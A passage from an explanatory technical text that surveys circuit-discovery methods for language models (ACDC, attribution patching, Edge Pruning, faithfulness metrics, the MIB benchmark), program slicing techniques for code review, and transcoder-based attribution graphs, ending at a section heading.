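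Backup heads are harder to deal with than a duplicated line of code such as the tax line, where each copy does the same thing whether or not the other is there. Backup heads change what they contribute once the main heads are removed, somewhat like an exception handler that runs only after the main code fails.

Deletion tests therefore underrate the main heads. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that backup heads restore about 70% of a lost contribution. If a name mover adds 2.0 to the logit difference, removing it would lower the difference by only 0.6. A researcher ranking heads by the effect of deletion would put it below a head that adds 1.0 and has no backup. Path patching avoids much of this problem because it can change the name mover's direct contribution to the output while the other heads keep their original activations. Wang and colleagues used it to find the name movers. Removing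 whole groups of heads also helps, but there are too many possible groups to try them all.

### ACDC

Finding the indirect-object circuit took many rounds of patching by hand. Conmy and colleagues automated the search with ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which removes connections one at a time. It judges each removal by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the full model's next-word probabilities *p* and the subgraph's probabilities *q*:

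KL = Σ *p* log(*p* / *q*), summed over the vocabulary.

The divergence is zero when the two match and grows as they differ more. The user supplies clean prompts, corrupted prompts and a threshold τ.

1. Start with the full graph and list its components in reverse order, from the output back to the input.
2. Take the next component on the list and one of its incoming edges.
3. Replace what passes along that edge with its value on the corrupted prompt, run the model, and average the KL divergence over the prompts.
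4. If the average has risen by less than τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.
5. After testing all the component's incoming edges, return to step 2. Stop when no components are left.

Here is how this goes on a toy graph with two components, A and B, and τ = 0.05:

| Edge tested | Rise in KL | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| B → output | 0.90 | keep |
| A → output | 0.02 | delete |
| input → output | 0.01 | delete |
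| A → B | 0.40 | keep |
| input → B | 0.03 | delete |
| input → A | 0.70 | keep |

The result is the chain input → A → B → output. Its total divergence is 0.06, which is more than τ even though no single deletion added that much. In GPT-2 small, which has around 32,000 edges, many small changes can add up to a large one, so the finished circuit has to be checked as a whole. Unlike ddmin, which retries failed deletions, ACDC visits each edge only once, so it may keep an edge that later deletions would have made removable.

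ACDC works backwards from the output, so by the time it reaches a component, it has already decided which of the component's outgoing edges to keep. If it kept none, the component can't affect the output, and ACDC can remove all the incoming edges without testing them.

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on circuits that people had already found by hand. In one task, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a two-digit number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had also identified, and recovered all five types of component in their circuit. Results on the other tasks varied, depending heavily on the corrupted prompts and, in one case, on the order in which ACDC tested a component's incoming edges. Conmy and colleagues describe the method as not robust.

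### Estimating effects with gradients

ACDC needs a separate run for nearly every edge it tests, which becomes expensive in large models. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. Let *L* be the logit difference and *a* a component's activation. The gradient ∂*L*/∂*a* gives the rate at which *L* changes as *a* changes slightly, and the estimate assumes that this rate holds all the way from the clean value to the corrupted one:

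estimated drop in *L* = (*a*_clean − *a*_corrupted) · ∂*L*/∂*a*, with the gradient taken on the clean run.

A single backward pass gives the gradients for every component. The calculation therefore takes two forward passes and one backward pass however many components there are, according to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025). Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same idea to edges by multiplying the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input.

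The estimate fails where the rate isn't constant. Suppose *L* rises one-for-one with *a* until *a* reaches 1, then stays flat. If the clean value of *a* is 4 and the corrupted value is 0, patching lowers *L* by 1. But the gradient at 4 is zero, so attribution patching estimates no effect.

Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient over *m* points between the corrupted run and the clean one:

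estimated drop = (*a*_clean − *a*_corrupted) · (1/*m*) Σ ∂*L*/∂*a*, summed over the *m* points.

With five evenly spaced points in the example, *a* takes the values 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4. The gradient is 1 at the first point and 0 at the rest, so the average gradient is 0.2 and the estimate is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, close to the true value of 1. EAP-IG applies this method to edges. One variant moves the model's input gradually from corrupted to clean, and another does the same with activations inside the network. Both need several backward passes instead of one.

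These errors also occur in real circuits. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) reports that attribution patching underestimates one key head in the indirect-object circuit by a factor of 4.4, and proposes a correction that accounts for how the gradient changes. On the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, the top five heads from attribution patching overlap by 70% with the top five from real patching, and the correction raises this to 83%. The correction improves circuits in most of the settings tested; the main exception is Google's Gemma 2 on the indirect-object task. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaces the ordinary gradient with one computed under modified rules, and finds that this works well for edges in Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta.

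### Learning which edges to keep

Edge Pruning, which Adithya Bhaskar and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses gradients in another way. It gives each edge a mask value α between 0 and 1 and sends a mixture along the edge:

α × (clean value) + (1 − α) × (corrupted value).

Training adjusts only the masks and keeps the network's weights fixed. It minimises the difference between the masked model's output and the full model's, plus a penalty for each edge kept. A mask value of 0.5 would be hard to interpret, so during training the method draws each value at random from a distribution that often gives exactly 0 or 1, and learns that distribution's parameters. At the end, it rounds each mask to 1, which keeps the edge, or 0, which deletes it.

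Training adjusts all the masks together, so an edge's score can reflect which other edges are missing. But the penalty needs careful tuning, training can be unstable, and the masks must be trained separately for each circuit size. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) address the last problem by picking a random circuit size at every training step. This gives them a single ranking of components, which can be cut off at any size. They found that training separate masks over a range of sizes takes about 50 times as much compute.

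### Scoring a circuit

Once a method has returned a circuit, the usual score is normalised faithfulness:

(circuit − ablated) / (full − ablated).

Here "circuit" is the model's behaviour with everything outside the circuit ablated, "full" is its behaviour when intact, and "ablated" is its behaviour with everything ablated. If the logit differences are 2.9, 3.5 and 0.5 respectively, the score is (2.9 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 0.80.

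Now suppose the researcher replaces the ablated activations with those from the prompt with the names swapped. Ablating everything then makes the model favour the other name, with a difference of −3.5. If the same circuit still reached 2.9, it would score 6.4 / 7.0 = 0.91. The score is higher than before only because the baseline is lower.

Scores can also exceed 1. If a circuit leaves out the heads that reduce the logit difference, its logit difference might be 4.1, giving a score of 1.2. Averaging over prompts can hide scores that are too high or too low. A circuit that scores 0.6 on half the prompts and 1.4 on the other half averages 1.0, even though it doesn't match the model on any of them.

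Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, surveyed the choices that go into faithfulness scores and found that seemingly minor changes in how researchers ablate can change a score a great deal. They conclude that a published score reflects the researchers' method as well as the circuit. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the type of ablation, the prompts used for it, and whether the researchers ablated whole components or single edges.

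Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance, since its logit difference falls short of the model's 3.56 by 0.46. They also built a much simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that lower the right answer's logit. It fell short by only 0.1, so it does better on faithfulness alone, although it leaves out heads that affect the model's output.

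Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness, which checks whether the circuit and the full model still behave alike when the same heads are removed from both. The simpler circuit fails when the name movers are removed, because it lacks the model's backups. The full circuit did well when heads were removed at random or by type. But when they searched for the most damaging combinations, they found sets of heads whose removal produced a gap between the circuit and the model of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit is evidently missing something, and the sets had no obvious interpretation. The circuit did better on minimality. For every head, they found some situation in which removing it changed the logit difference by at least 1%, though that is a low threshold.

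Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned such criteria into statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. The sufficiency test compares a circuit's faithfulness with that of randomly drawn circuits. The independence test checks whether the model's output after the circuit is removed is still statistically related to the original output. If it is, part of the mechanism lies outside the circuit. The minimality test compares the effect of removing an edge from the circuit with the effect of removing a randomly added edge. They applied the tests to six published circuits. The circuits deliberately built into small transformers met the criteria, while those found in trained models met them only to varying degrees.

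### Accuracy on a shared benchmark

*MIB* (2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which lets researchers compare methods for finding circuits on the same tasks. The tasks are identifying indirect objects, arithmetic, and simple and harder multiple-choice questions, and the benchmark uses four models, from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Each method supplies circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model's edges, and the benchmark computes their normalised faithfulness on data that entrants can't see.

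It then summarises the results in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) averages faithfulness over circuit sizes, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) averages how far faithfulness is from 1, so 0 is best. CMD is usually more relevant to a reviewer, because CPR scores circuits higher when they outperform the model, and a reviewer wants a circuit that behaves as the model does, including where the model behaves badly.

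Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report the results of an open competition on the benchmark. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, entered a refinement of EAP-IG. They had noticed that some edges seem to help on some prompts and hurt on others, so they recomputed the scores on resampled data and dropped edges whose sign was unstable. These are some of the CMD scores:

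| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 | Indirect object, Qwen 2.5 | Simple multiple choice, Llama 3.1 | Harder science questions, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| EAP, resampling | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, varying inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, varying activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
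| Nikankin and colleagues | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.45 | no entry |

Integrated gradients help a lot on the indirect-object task in Qwen 2.5, but not on the Llama tasks shown here. Nikankin and colleagues' method is among the best on the indirect-object task but far behind plain EAP on the multiple-choice task in Llama, although that test has only 50 items. In the EAP rows for GPT-2, switching from mean ablation to resampling cuts the error from 0.29 to 0.03. The benchmark scores every circuit with resampling, so part of this gap may come from using mean ablation to find a circuit and resampling to score it.

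Combining methods also helped in the competition. One team ran Edge Pruning starting from EAP-IG scores, then averaged the resulting scores with those from EAP and both forms of EAP-IG. This gave the best CPR scores among the entries.

By September 2026, Arora and colleagues' method led the benchmark's public ranking with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. A circuit that matched the model exactly at every size would score about 1. The winning circuits therefore favour the right answer several times as strongly as the model does, so they imitate the model poorly even though they do the task well. Arora and colleagues themselves criticise CPR for having no upper limit and for being dominated by large circuits, which lets even a random ranking score about 0.25. They propose measuring how often a circuit favours the right answer, with more weight on small circuits. On that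 measure, their method beats integrated gradients for some kinds of component and does slightly worse for others.

### What a small circuit costs

In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) compared the size of circuits in GPT-2 small with the number of model runs needed to find them. MechRL uses reinforcement learning to train a policy, a small neural network that decides which edges to remove next. EAP-IG first narrows the graph to its 3,000 highest-scoring edges. At each step, the policy removes up to 30 edges, removes all of one component's outgoing edges, or stops. It receives a reward for a smaller circuit and a large penalty if faithfulness falls below a target. Khadka trained one policy on 12 variants of three tasks, then tested it on seven new tasks.

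Faithfulness is defined differently here, as 1 minus the ratio of the circuit's KL divergence to the divergence with every edge cut, so the figures are not comparable with the 87% for the indirect-object circuit. Khadka looked for the smallest circuits from ACDC and EAP-IG that scored at least 0.9, and compared them with the policy's circuits. The table gives four of the ten tasks, with faithfulness in brackets.

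| Task | ACDC: edges | ACDC: runs | EAP-IG: edges | MechRL: edges | MechRL: runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 211 (0.90) | 11,918 | 1,000 (0.91) | 1,123 (0.96) | 2,528 |
| Greater-than | 84 (0.94) | 4,383 | 100 (0.93) | 464 (0.98) | 2,529 |
| Simple syllogism | 108 (0.93) | 7,682 | target missed at 3,000 | 290 (0.92) | 2,446 |
| Country and capital | 113 (0.72) | 5,171 | 3,000 (0.89) | 650 (0.89) | 2,364 |

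ACDC finds the smallest faithful circuit on nine of the ten tasks, but it takes a lot of compute every time. EAP-IG needs no further runs once it has its scores. It does well on tasks that depend on a few strong connections, such as greater-than, but has to keep most of the candidate edges on others. On the country-and-capital task, ACDC never reached 0.9 at any threshold Khadka tried.

The run counts for MechRL exclude about 600,000 runs to train the policy, which are spread over all later uses. They also exclude about 40,000 runs of extra training for each new task, including the syllogism and country-and-capital tasks in the table. With that extra training, MechRL needs more runs than ACDC and still returns larger circuits. Khadka acknowledges this and claims only that a program can learn a search procedure that carries over to new tasks. Without the extra training, the policy's circuits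 for the simple syllogism and country-and-capital tasks scored 0.83 and 0.84.

The policy improved on the ranking it started from. On nine of the ten tasks, its circuit was at least as faithful as one built from the same number of top-scoring EAP-IG edges. Between 30% and 50% of the edges the policy kept were not among those top-scoring edges, and deleting them lowered faithfulness on nine tasks.

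Some behaviours may not have a small circuit at this level of detail. Khadka wanted to include induction, a closely studied behaviour in which a model continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. But finding a faithful circuit for it in GPT-2 small required a candidate set of around 16,000 edges, about half of the graph, so Khadka left the task out.

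## Following dependencies through a program

Deletion tools such as ddmin run a program many times to find which lines a behaviour depends on. Program slicing instead traces how values pass from one line to another. Mark Weiser defined it in 1979 as a debugging aid. A programmer who sees a wrong value gives the tool a variable and a line, together called the slicing criterion. The tool returns the slice, the set of statements that can affect that variable at that line. The programmer can ignore the rest while looking for the fault.

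Weiser required a slice to be a runnable program that computes the same values for the chosen variable as the original. Many later tools only highlight the slice's statements in an editor, which is enough for reading the code.

### The dependence graph

Slicers work with two kinds of dependence. Line B has a data dependence on line A if A sets a variable that B reads and execution can get from A to B without setting the variable again. Line 11 of `total` has a data dependence on line 2 because, when an order has no discounts, the value of `net` set on line 2 reaches the return unchanged. If someone added `net = 0` above line 2, line 11 would not depend on the new line, since line 2 always overwrites the value.

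A line has a control dependence on a condition if the condition decides whether the line runs. Line 5 has a control dependence on line 4, and line 7 has one on line 6.

In the dependence graph, each line is a node and each dependence is an edge. These are the edges for `total`, with the header (line 1) as the source of the arguments:

| Line | Data dependence on | Control dependence on |
|---|---|---|
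| 2 | 1 | none |
| 3 | 1 | none |
| 4 | 1 | none |
| 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | none |
| 7 | 2, 5 | 6 |
| 8 | 1 | none |
| 9 | none | none |
| 10 | 9 | none |
| 11 | 2, 5, 7, 8 | none |

The backward slice of the return value is everything reachable from line 11 along these edges:

1. Line 11 leads to lines 2, 5, 7 and 8.
2. Line 5 leads to line 4, and line 7 leads to line 6.
3. Lines 2, 4, 6 and 8 lead only to the header, so the search stops.

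The slice is lines 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 11, plus the header. It leaves out the logging call and the banner, and it holds for every order. Once the graph exists, the search visits each node at most once, so its running time is proportional to the size of the slice (Ernst, 1994, *Practical fine-grained static slicing of optimized code*).

However, a slice can finish when the original program doesn't. Gallagher and Binkley, in *Program Slicing*, give the example of a program that loops forever and only then sets `y` to 2. Its slice on `y` contains only the assignment, so it finishes at once. Similarly, if `log_order` hung, `total` would never return, but its slice would return 120. A reviewer checking for hangs therefore can't rely on a slice of the return value.

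Dicing subtracts one slice from another. Gallagher and Binkley describe a program that counts lines correctly but reports one character too many. Removing the slice for the line count from the slice for the character count leaves two statements, one of which is the faulty `chars = 1`. Dicing misses the fault if the correct output also depends on the faulty code, or if the fault is a missing statement.

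### Slicing a single run

A dynamic slice follows only the dependences that occurred in one run. In the run `total(50, 2, "UK", None)`, lines 5 and 7 did not execute, so line 11 got `net` from line 2 and `tax` from line 8. The dynamic slice is lines 2, 8 and 11, the same three that ddmin reached after 27 tests. Lines 4 and 6 did execute, but the slice leaves them out because none of its three lines depended on them.

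A dynamic slice can miss the fault even when it starts from a wrong output. Suppose the author mistakenly typed `qty > 1000` on line 6, so a British customer who orders 200 items at 1 each pays 240 instead of 192. The dynamic slice of the 240 is again lines 2, 8 and 11, and all three are correct. The fault stopped line 7 from running, and a dynamic slice contains only code that ran.

Relevant slicing deals with this by adding conditions that could have changed the result by going the other way. A condition qualifies if two things are true:

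- In the observed run, nothing set the variable between the condition and the line that read it.
- The branch that the run did not take could have set it.

Lines 4 and 6 both qualify, because lines 5 and 7 would have set `net`. The relevant slice is therefore lines 2, 4, 6, 8 and 11, including the mistyped condition on line 6. (Tibor Gyimóthy and colleagues published an efficient algorithm for computing relevant slices in 1999.) The slice wouldn't include a fault on line 5, such as the 0.09 typed for 0.9 in the first section, but the reader would see that a coupon could have changed the price and would know where to look. But the tool has to analyse branches that never ran, so it has the same difficulties as static slicing.

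Conditioned slicing, a compromise between static and dynamic slicing, keeps what matters for every input that meets a stated condition. If the condition is that `coupon` is `None`, the slice drops lines 4 and 5 but keeps lines 6 and 7. The tool has to work out which paths are possible under the condition, using path conditions.

### Why static slices grow

Static slices of real programs are often too large to help much. Ernst remarks that interesting results tend to depend, directly or indirectly, on most of the computation before them, so a full static slice includes most of a program. Some of these dependencies are real, but the tool includes others only because it cannot rule them out.

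Pointers are one cause. Consider three lines of code:

```
a.price = 50
b.price = 0
return a.price
```

The second line matters only if `a` and `b` refer to the same object. Slicers use a points-to analysis, which lists the objects each name may refer to. If the lists for `a` and `b` overlap, the slicer has to keep the second line and everything it depends on.

Function calls can also bring irrelevant code into a slice. Ernst gives the example of a program that calls `abs` in two places. A simple slicer that starts from one call enters the body of `abs`, traces the result back to the argument, and then adds the arguments of both calls to the slice. To avoid this, the slicer has to record which call it came from (the calling context), which takes more memory and time.

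Some languages add further dependences. Sridharan, Fink and Bodík note in *Thin Slicing* that many Java statements act as hidden conditions because they might throw an exception. Many of the statements after such a statement have a control dependence on it.

In their measurements, a slicer that ignored calling context returned 8,067 statements for one fault in NanoXML, a small XML parser, out of about 22,000 in the program and the library code it uses. A more precise slicer that tracked calling context returned 381. On the larger programs, however, the more precise slicer ran out of memory after its graph passed 10 million nodes.

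Better analysis can't shrink a slice when the dependences are real. Gallagher and Binkley report on dependence clusters, which are sets of statements that all depend on one another, so a slice from any one of them includes the whole cluster. In one study of 45 programs, 30 had a cluster containing at least 20% of the code, and one had a cluster containing 94%. In another case, slicing a 78,000-line content management system to find code affected by database changes cut 191,173 instructions to 70,050. That is a large reduction for an automatic analysis, but 70,050 instructions are still far too many for a person to read.

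One remedy is to display only the dependences within a chosen number of steps, as Ernst's slicer can. In `total`, one step back from line 11 gives lines 2, 5, 7 and 8, and the programmer can then ask for more.

### Thin slices

Sridharan and colleagues argue that the main problem with slicing is its definition of relevance, because a statement can affect a value without interesting the reader. A thin slice keeps only producers, the statements that compute or copy the value. It drops statements that explain why the value took that route, such as conditions and the code that sets up data structures.

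Their example is a Java program that reads full names, stores the first names in a list and later prints them. Given "John Doe", it prints "Joh". The ordinary slice from the print statement contains all the code in the example, including the code that creates the list and passes it around. The thin slice contains six statements, which lead back to the fault:

1. The program prints `firstName`.
2. That value came from a call to the list's `get`.
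3. `get` read it from an array.
4. `add` had written it to the array.
5. The reading function had passed it to `add`.
6. The same function had cut it out of the full name, and stopped one character too early.

The starting statement is a producer, and so is any statement that writes a value another producer uses directly. Following a pointer to reach an object does not count as direct use, so the slice leaves out how the program found the list.

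The thin slice of the return value of `total` is lines 2, 5, 7, 8 and 11. It includes both discounts but not the conditions under which they apply, so a reviewer would see the mistyped 0.09 on line 5 but not the mistyped 1000 on line 6. Sridharan and colleagues found that when a condition mattered, it was nearly always close to a statement in the thin slice, as line 6 is to line 7. The reviewer can expand a thin slice to show the conditions, or to show why two names refer to the same object. Expanding everything gives the ordinary slice.

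Sridharan and colleagues measured the benefit by simulating a programmer who starts from a failure and reads outwards through the dependence graph, nearest statements first, until reaching the fault. Across 13 faults planted in four Java programs, the simulated programmer read 173 statements with thin slices and 579 with ordinary ones, or 3.3 times as many. In a second experiment, where the task was to find out why certain type conversions could never fail, ordinary slices required reading 9.4 times as many statements as thin ones.

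The factor of 9.4 depends heavily on the Java compiler `javac`, which accounts for four of the 22 conversions but 4,842 of the 6,172 statements inspected with ordinary slices. Without those four conversions, the factor is about 3, close to the result for faults. The figures leave out six planted faults where no kind of slice helped. Five of these were deep inside a calculation that condenses its whole input into one number, so everything in the calculation was relevant.

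The simulation made both methods look better than they would in practice, because Sridharan and colleagues worked out in advance which conditions mattered and counted only those. A real programmer would have to find them. Thin slicing also needs a good points-to analysis. With a less precise one, finding one fault meant inspecting 431 statements instead of 25.

The comparison also shows that the size of a slice can be a poor measure of how much a programmer has to read. For the NanoXML fault, tracking calling context cut the ordinary slice from 8,067 statements to 381, but the simulated programmer still read 26 statements, down from 32. Most of the larger slice was too far from the failure for the programmer to reach.

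### Slices for regression failures

Reviewers often have two versions of a program, and a slicer can use both. When a test passes on the old version but fails on the new one (a regression failure), the slicer runs the test on each version, aligns the two traces step by step, and looks for where they diverge.

DualSlice, an earlier tool, keeps steps that occur in only one of the two traces or produce different values in each. InPreSS, which builds on it, also replaces each unchanged stretch of code with a one-line summary of its inputs and outputs. Badihi and Rubin (2026) argue in *CoReX* that both tools discard information people need. In one of their examples, the old code writes a year as "yy" if it has exactly two digits, and the new code does so if it has fewer than four. The test uses the year "003", so the new version returns the wrong format. Both tools drop the lines that set the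 year and the expected format because those lines are the same in both versions. The reader then sees a failed comparison without the input or the expected format.

Badihi and Rubin surveyed 55 people in eight countries, each of whom examined one of six simplified failures. They describe the group as experienced developers, but 50 of the 55 were students, many with some industry experience. The main results were:

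- 44 of the 55 marked at least one of these unchanged context statements as relevant.
- 43 marked none of the statements that merely pass a changed value along.
- 46 ranked a view with context first, ahead of the views from DualSlice and InPreSS.

People didn't want all the context, though, and on average picked 56% of it. In the date example, none of the nine participants picked the lines that set the month, day and time.

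CoReX follows these preferences. It keeps unchanged statements that feed into the changed code or the test's final check, so the year and the expected format stay. It puts unchanged statements that feed only into summarised code, such as the month, day and time, inside the summary, which the reader can still open.

Badihi and Rubin ran the tools on 286 real regressions in Java projects. The table gives the average number of execution steps in each kind of slice, so a line that runs 500 times can count 500 times.

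| | 278 regressions within a project | 8 failures after a library upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trace | 36,025 | 31,743 |
| Full dynamic slice | 17,156 | 13,782 |
| DualSlice | 1,398 | 2,618 |
| InPreSS | 72 | 342 |
| CoReX | 185 | 1,145 |

The full dynamic slice keeps nearly half the trace, so restricting a slice to one run doesn't make it short. CoReX reduces the slice to about 1% of its size in the larger group of failures. The paper's headline average of 665 steps gives the eight library failures as much weight as the other 278 combined. Weighting every failure equally gives an average of about 212 steps.

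CoReX's slices also matched the survey answers best. On a score that combines how many relevant statements a tool keeps with how many irrelevant ones it leaves out, CoReX got 93%, InPreSS 74% and DualSlice 63%. But this comparison used the same six failures and survey answers that had guided CoReX's design, so its high score is unsurprising. Badihi and Rubin say a test on different programs would be useful. They didn't test whether CoReX helps anyone fix a fault. A later section covers experiments on whether slices help programmers.

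The tool is slow. It took an average of 55 minutes per failure in the larger group and about eight hours for a library upgrade. Badihi and Rubin suggest running it in the background as soon as a test fails.

### Slices from language models

Conventional slicers need a separate analysis for each programming language and work poorly on incomplete or very large code. Language models can read such code, so several groups have tried asking a model for the slice directly.

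*Program Slicing in the Era of Large Language Models* (Shahandashti, Mohajer and colleagues, 2024) tested four models on slicing 100 short Java programs that solve programming puzzles. The best model, GPT-4o, found 61% of the dependences in the static slices, but only 7% of its static slices and none of its dynamic slices were exactly right.

They then examined 92 wrong static slices by hand. The most common cause was complicated control flow, such as nested loops and conditions, and the errors were most often in lines that declare or set variables. In one example, both branches of an `if` could set the chosen variable, but the model might keep only the first branch's assignment. Telling the model where and why it had gone wrong raised its accuracy by only 3.9%.

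SliceMate (Chang, Shi and colleagues, *SLICEMATE*, 2025) divides slicing among three language-model agents. The first drafts a slice, starting with the function that contains the criterion and adding other functions as the draft calls them. The second checks for irrelevant and missing statements, and the third repairs the slice. The last two repeat until the checker finds no more problems or they reach a limit. Chang and colleagues tested it on 2,200 programs of 5 to 8,577 lines, with human-annotated slices. On the large programs, which averaged 2,106 statements, they report accuracy up to 63% higher than the best competing tool, for about $0.15 per slice. However, the checker is also a language model and can miss the same dependence that the drafting agent missed.

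*SLICEFORMER* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small model specifically for slicing. Part of the training hides the lines that a value comes from or goes to, and the model has to fill them in. When it writes a slice, it can use only tokens that occur in the original program. It also abandons a draft if adding a statement makes the draft's structure less like the original program's.

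The table shows how often several slicers got the whole slice right. NS-Slicer is an earlier trained model that predicts separately for each statement whether it belongs in the slice.

| Slicer | Java puzzles (Shahandashti and colleagues) | Short Java programs (SliceFormer's test) | Short Python programs (SliceFormer's test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.3% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5 | not tested | 14.0% | 13.0% |
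| NS-Slicer | 0% | 85.8% | 61.3% |
| SliceFormer | not tested | 92.2% | 83.2% |

The programs used to test SliceFormer were short, averaging 19 lines in Java and 26 in Python. Its output was scored against a conventional slicer's, so the test measures how well SliceFormer imitates a tool that already handles these programs. SliceFormer may also do worse on other kinds of code, since the example slices it learned from came from the same collection as its test programs. NS-Slicer scored 85.8% on Java programs from the collection it was trained on but 0% on the puzzles, though changes made to prepare the puzzles may have contributed. The GPT-4o and GPT-5 scores are a poor guide to what newer models can do.

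As with debloated programs, a missing line is worse for a reviewer than an extra one. If a model left lines 4 and 5 out of the slice of `total`, a reviewer who relied on the slice would never see the mistyped discount. SliceFormer's restrictions prevent it from inventing code but not from leaving a line out.

Even a low error rate adds up over a review. If a reviewer relies on ten slices, and each independently has the same chance of being exact as in SliceFormer's test, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.922¹⁰, or about 56%, for Java and about 84% for Python. Some of the wrong slices would only contain extra lines, but nothing marks which slices are wrong or how.

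Running the slice and the original program on the same inputs can expose some omissions, if the slice is complete enough to run. If the chosen value differs, the slice is wrong, but a match shows only that the slice gives the right value for those inputs. Conventional static slicers can miss dependences too. Sridharan and colleagues say that Java tools typically miss some when a program uses reflection, which lets it choose a method by name while running. A reviewer can watch for these gaps because they come from known language features, whereas a language model can miss a dependence in ordinary code.

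### Slicing a change forwards

A forward slice starts from a statement and follows dependences forward to everything the statement can affect. A reviewer would naturally start from the lines that a patch edits. The method works the same way whether a person or an AI agent wrote the patch.

Suppose someone asks an agent to change the thank-you message in `total`. If the patch edits only line 9, the forward slice is lines 9 and 10, so the reviewer knows the price can't change. Now suppose the agent also rewrites line 2 to round the amount. The dependence table shows that lines 5, 7 and 11 use the `net` from line 2, so the forward slice includes the return value. It then continues into every function that uses the result of `total`, perhaps one that calculates refunds. The list of edits in a pull request would show the new line 2, but not the refund code in another file.

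Forward slices also help choose which tests to rerun. Gallagher and Binkley explain that only tests that execute an affected statement need to be rerun. This rule is cautious and can select unnecessary tests. An edit to line 7 affects line 11, which every order reaches, so tests on small orders are rerun even though they never execute line 7.

A related technique extracts a smaller program that contains only the changed computations. In Gallagher and Binkley's example, a patch corrects the starting value of the line counter in a program that counts characters, words and lines. The extracted program counts only lines, so there is less code to run and read.

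The slicer has to trace deleted code through the old version of the program, because the new version has no lines to start from. If a patch removed the coupon discount, the slicer would start from lines 4 and 5 of the old version and find that they affected lines 7 and 11. This matters when a patch removes an error check, since every remaining line may look correct.

Forward slices grow for the same reasons as backward ones. In the program where one cluster holds 94% of the code, an edit to any statement in the cluster can affect all the others, so the forward slice includes almost the whole program.

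## Following one model output back through the network

An attribution graph is the neural-network counterpart of a dynamic slice. It traces the word a model produced on one prompt back to the words of that prompt. In a network, almost every part feeds into every later part, so each edge also needs a number giving the size of its contribution. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, developed the version that most later studies use and applied it to a small 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

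### Replacing the MLPs with features

Activation patching shows which heads and MLPs matter, but not what they compute. The neurons inside the MLPs are smaller units, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One likely reason is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a transcoder, a second network that imitates the MLPs using features. Each feature is inactive on most text and tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a mention of Texas. If *x* is the residual stream at some layer, the feature activations there are

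*a* = JumpReLU(*W*ₑ*x*),

where *W*ₑ is a learned matrix and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. More learned matrices turn the activations back into an estimate of the MLPs' output. Training minimises the squared error of that estimate plus a penalty for active features, which keeps most features at zero on any given token.

In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one, which shortens the graphs. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a transcoder with separate features for each layer gives a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, while the cross-layer version needs only features at layer 1. However, the original model may actually work in steps, with Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, and the shorter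 graph would hide this.

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Training a transcoder takes a lot of computing time. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor, for the version of Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, and 3,844 hours for the version with 9 billion. The 2026 studies of language models described below mostly use open models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. Neither these models nor Claude 3.5 Haiku is close to the most capable current models.

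When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs in the 18-layer model with their best transcoder, the most likely next word stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. They had chosen prompts on which the original model predicted the correct next word with a probability below 80%, so the figure leaves out the easiest cases.

### A copy that is exact on one prompt

A replacement that gives a different answer half the time can't explain a particular output. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model with three changes:

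1. The transcoder replaces the MLPs, and a constant at each layer and position makes up the difference between its output and the true one. In the graph, these constants are error nodes.
2. The attention weights stay fixed at the values observed on this prompt. Heads still move information between positions, but in fixed proportions.
3. The rescaling step before each component normally divides by a number that depends on the input. That number also stays fixed at its observed value.

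The copy's output on this prompt exactly matches the original's because the constants correct for every difference between the two. The match therefore isn't evidence that the copy reaches the output in the same way. The constants would be wrong for another prompt.

Freezing these values makes the effects between features linear, so doubling a feature's activation doubles its direct effect on later features. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same algorithm, notes that the direct effects are then exact but don't include a feature's effect on the attention patterns. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model that takes images as well as text. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in steps, so each graph covers one prompt at one step.

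### Edge weights and influence

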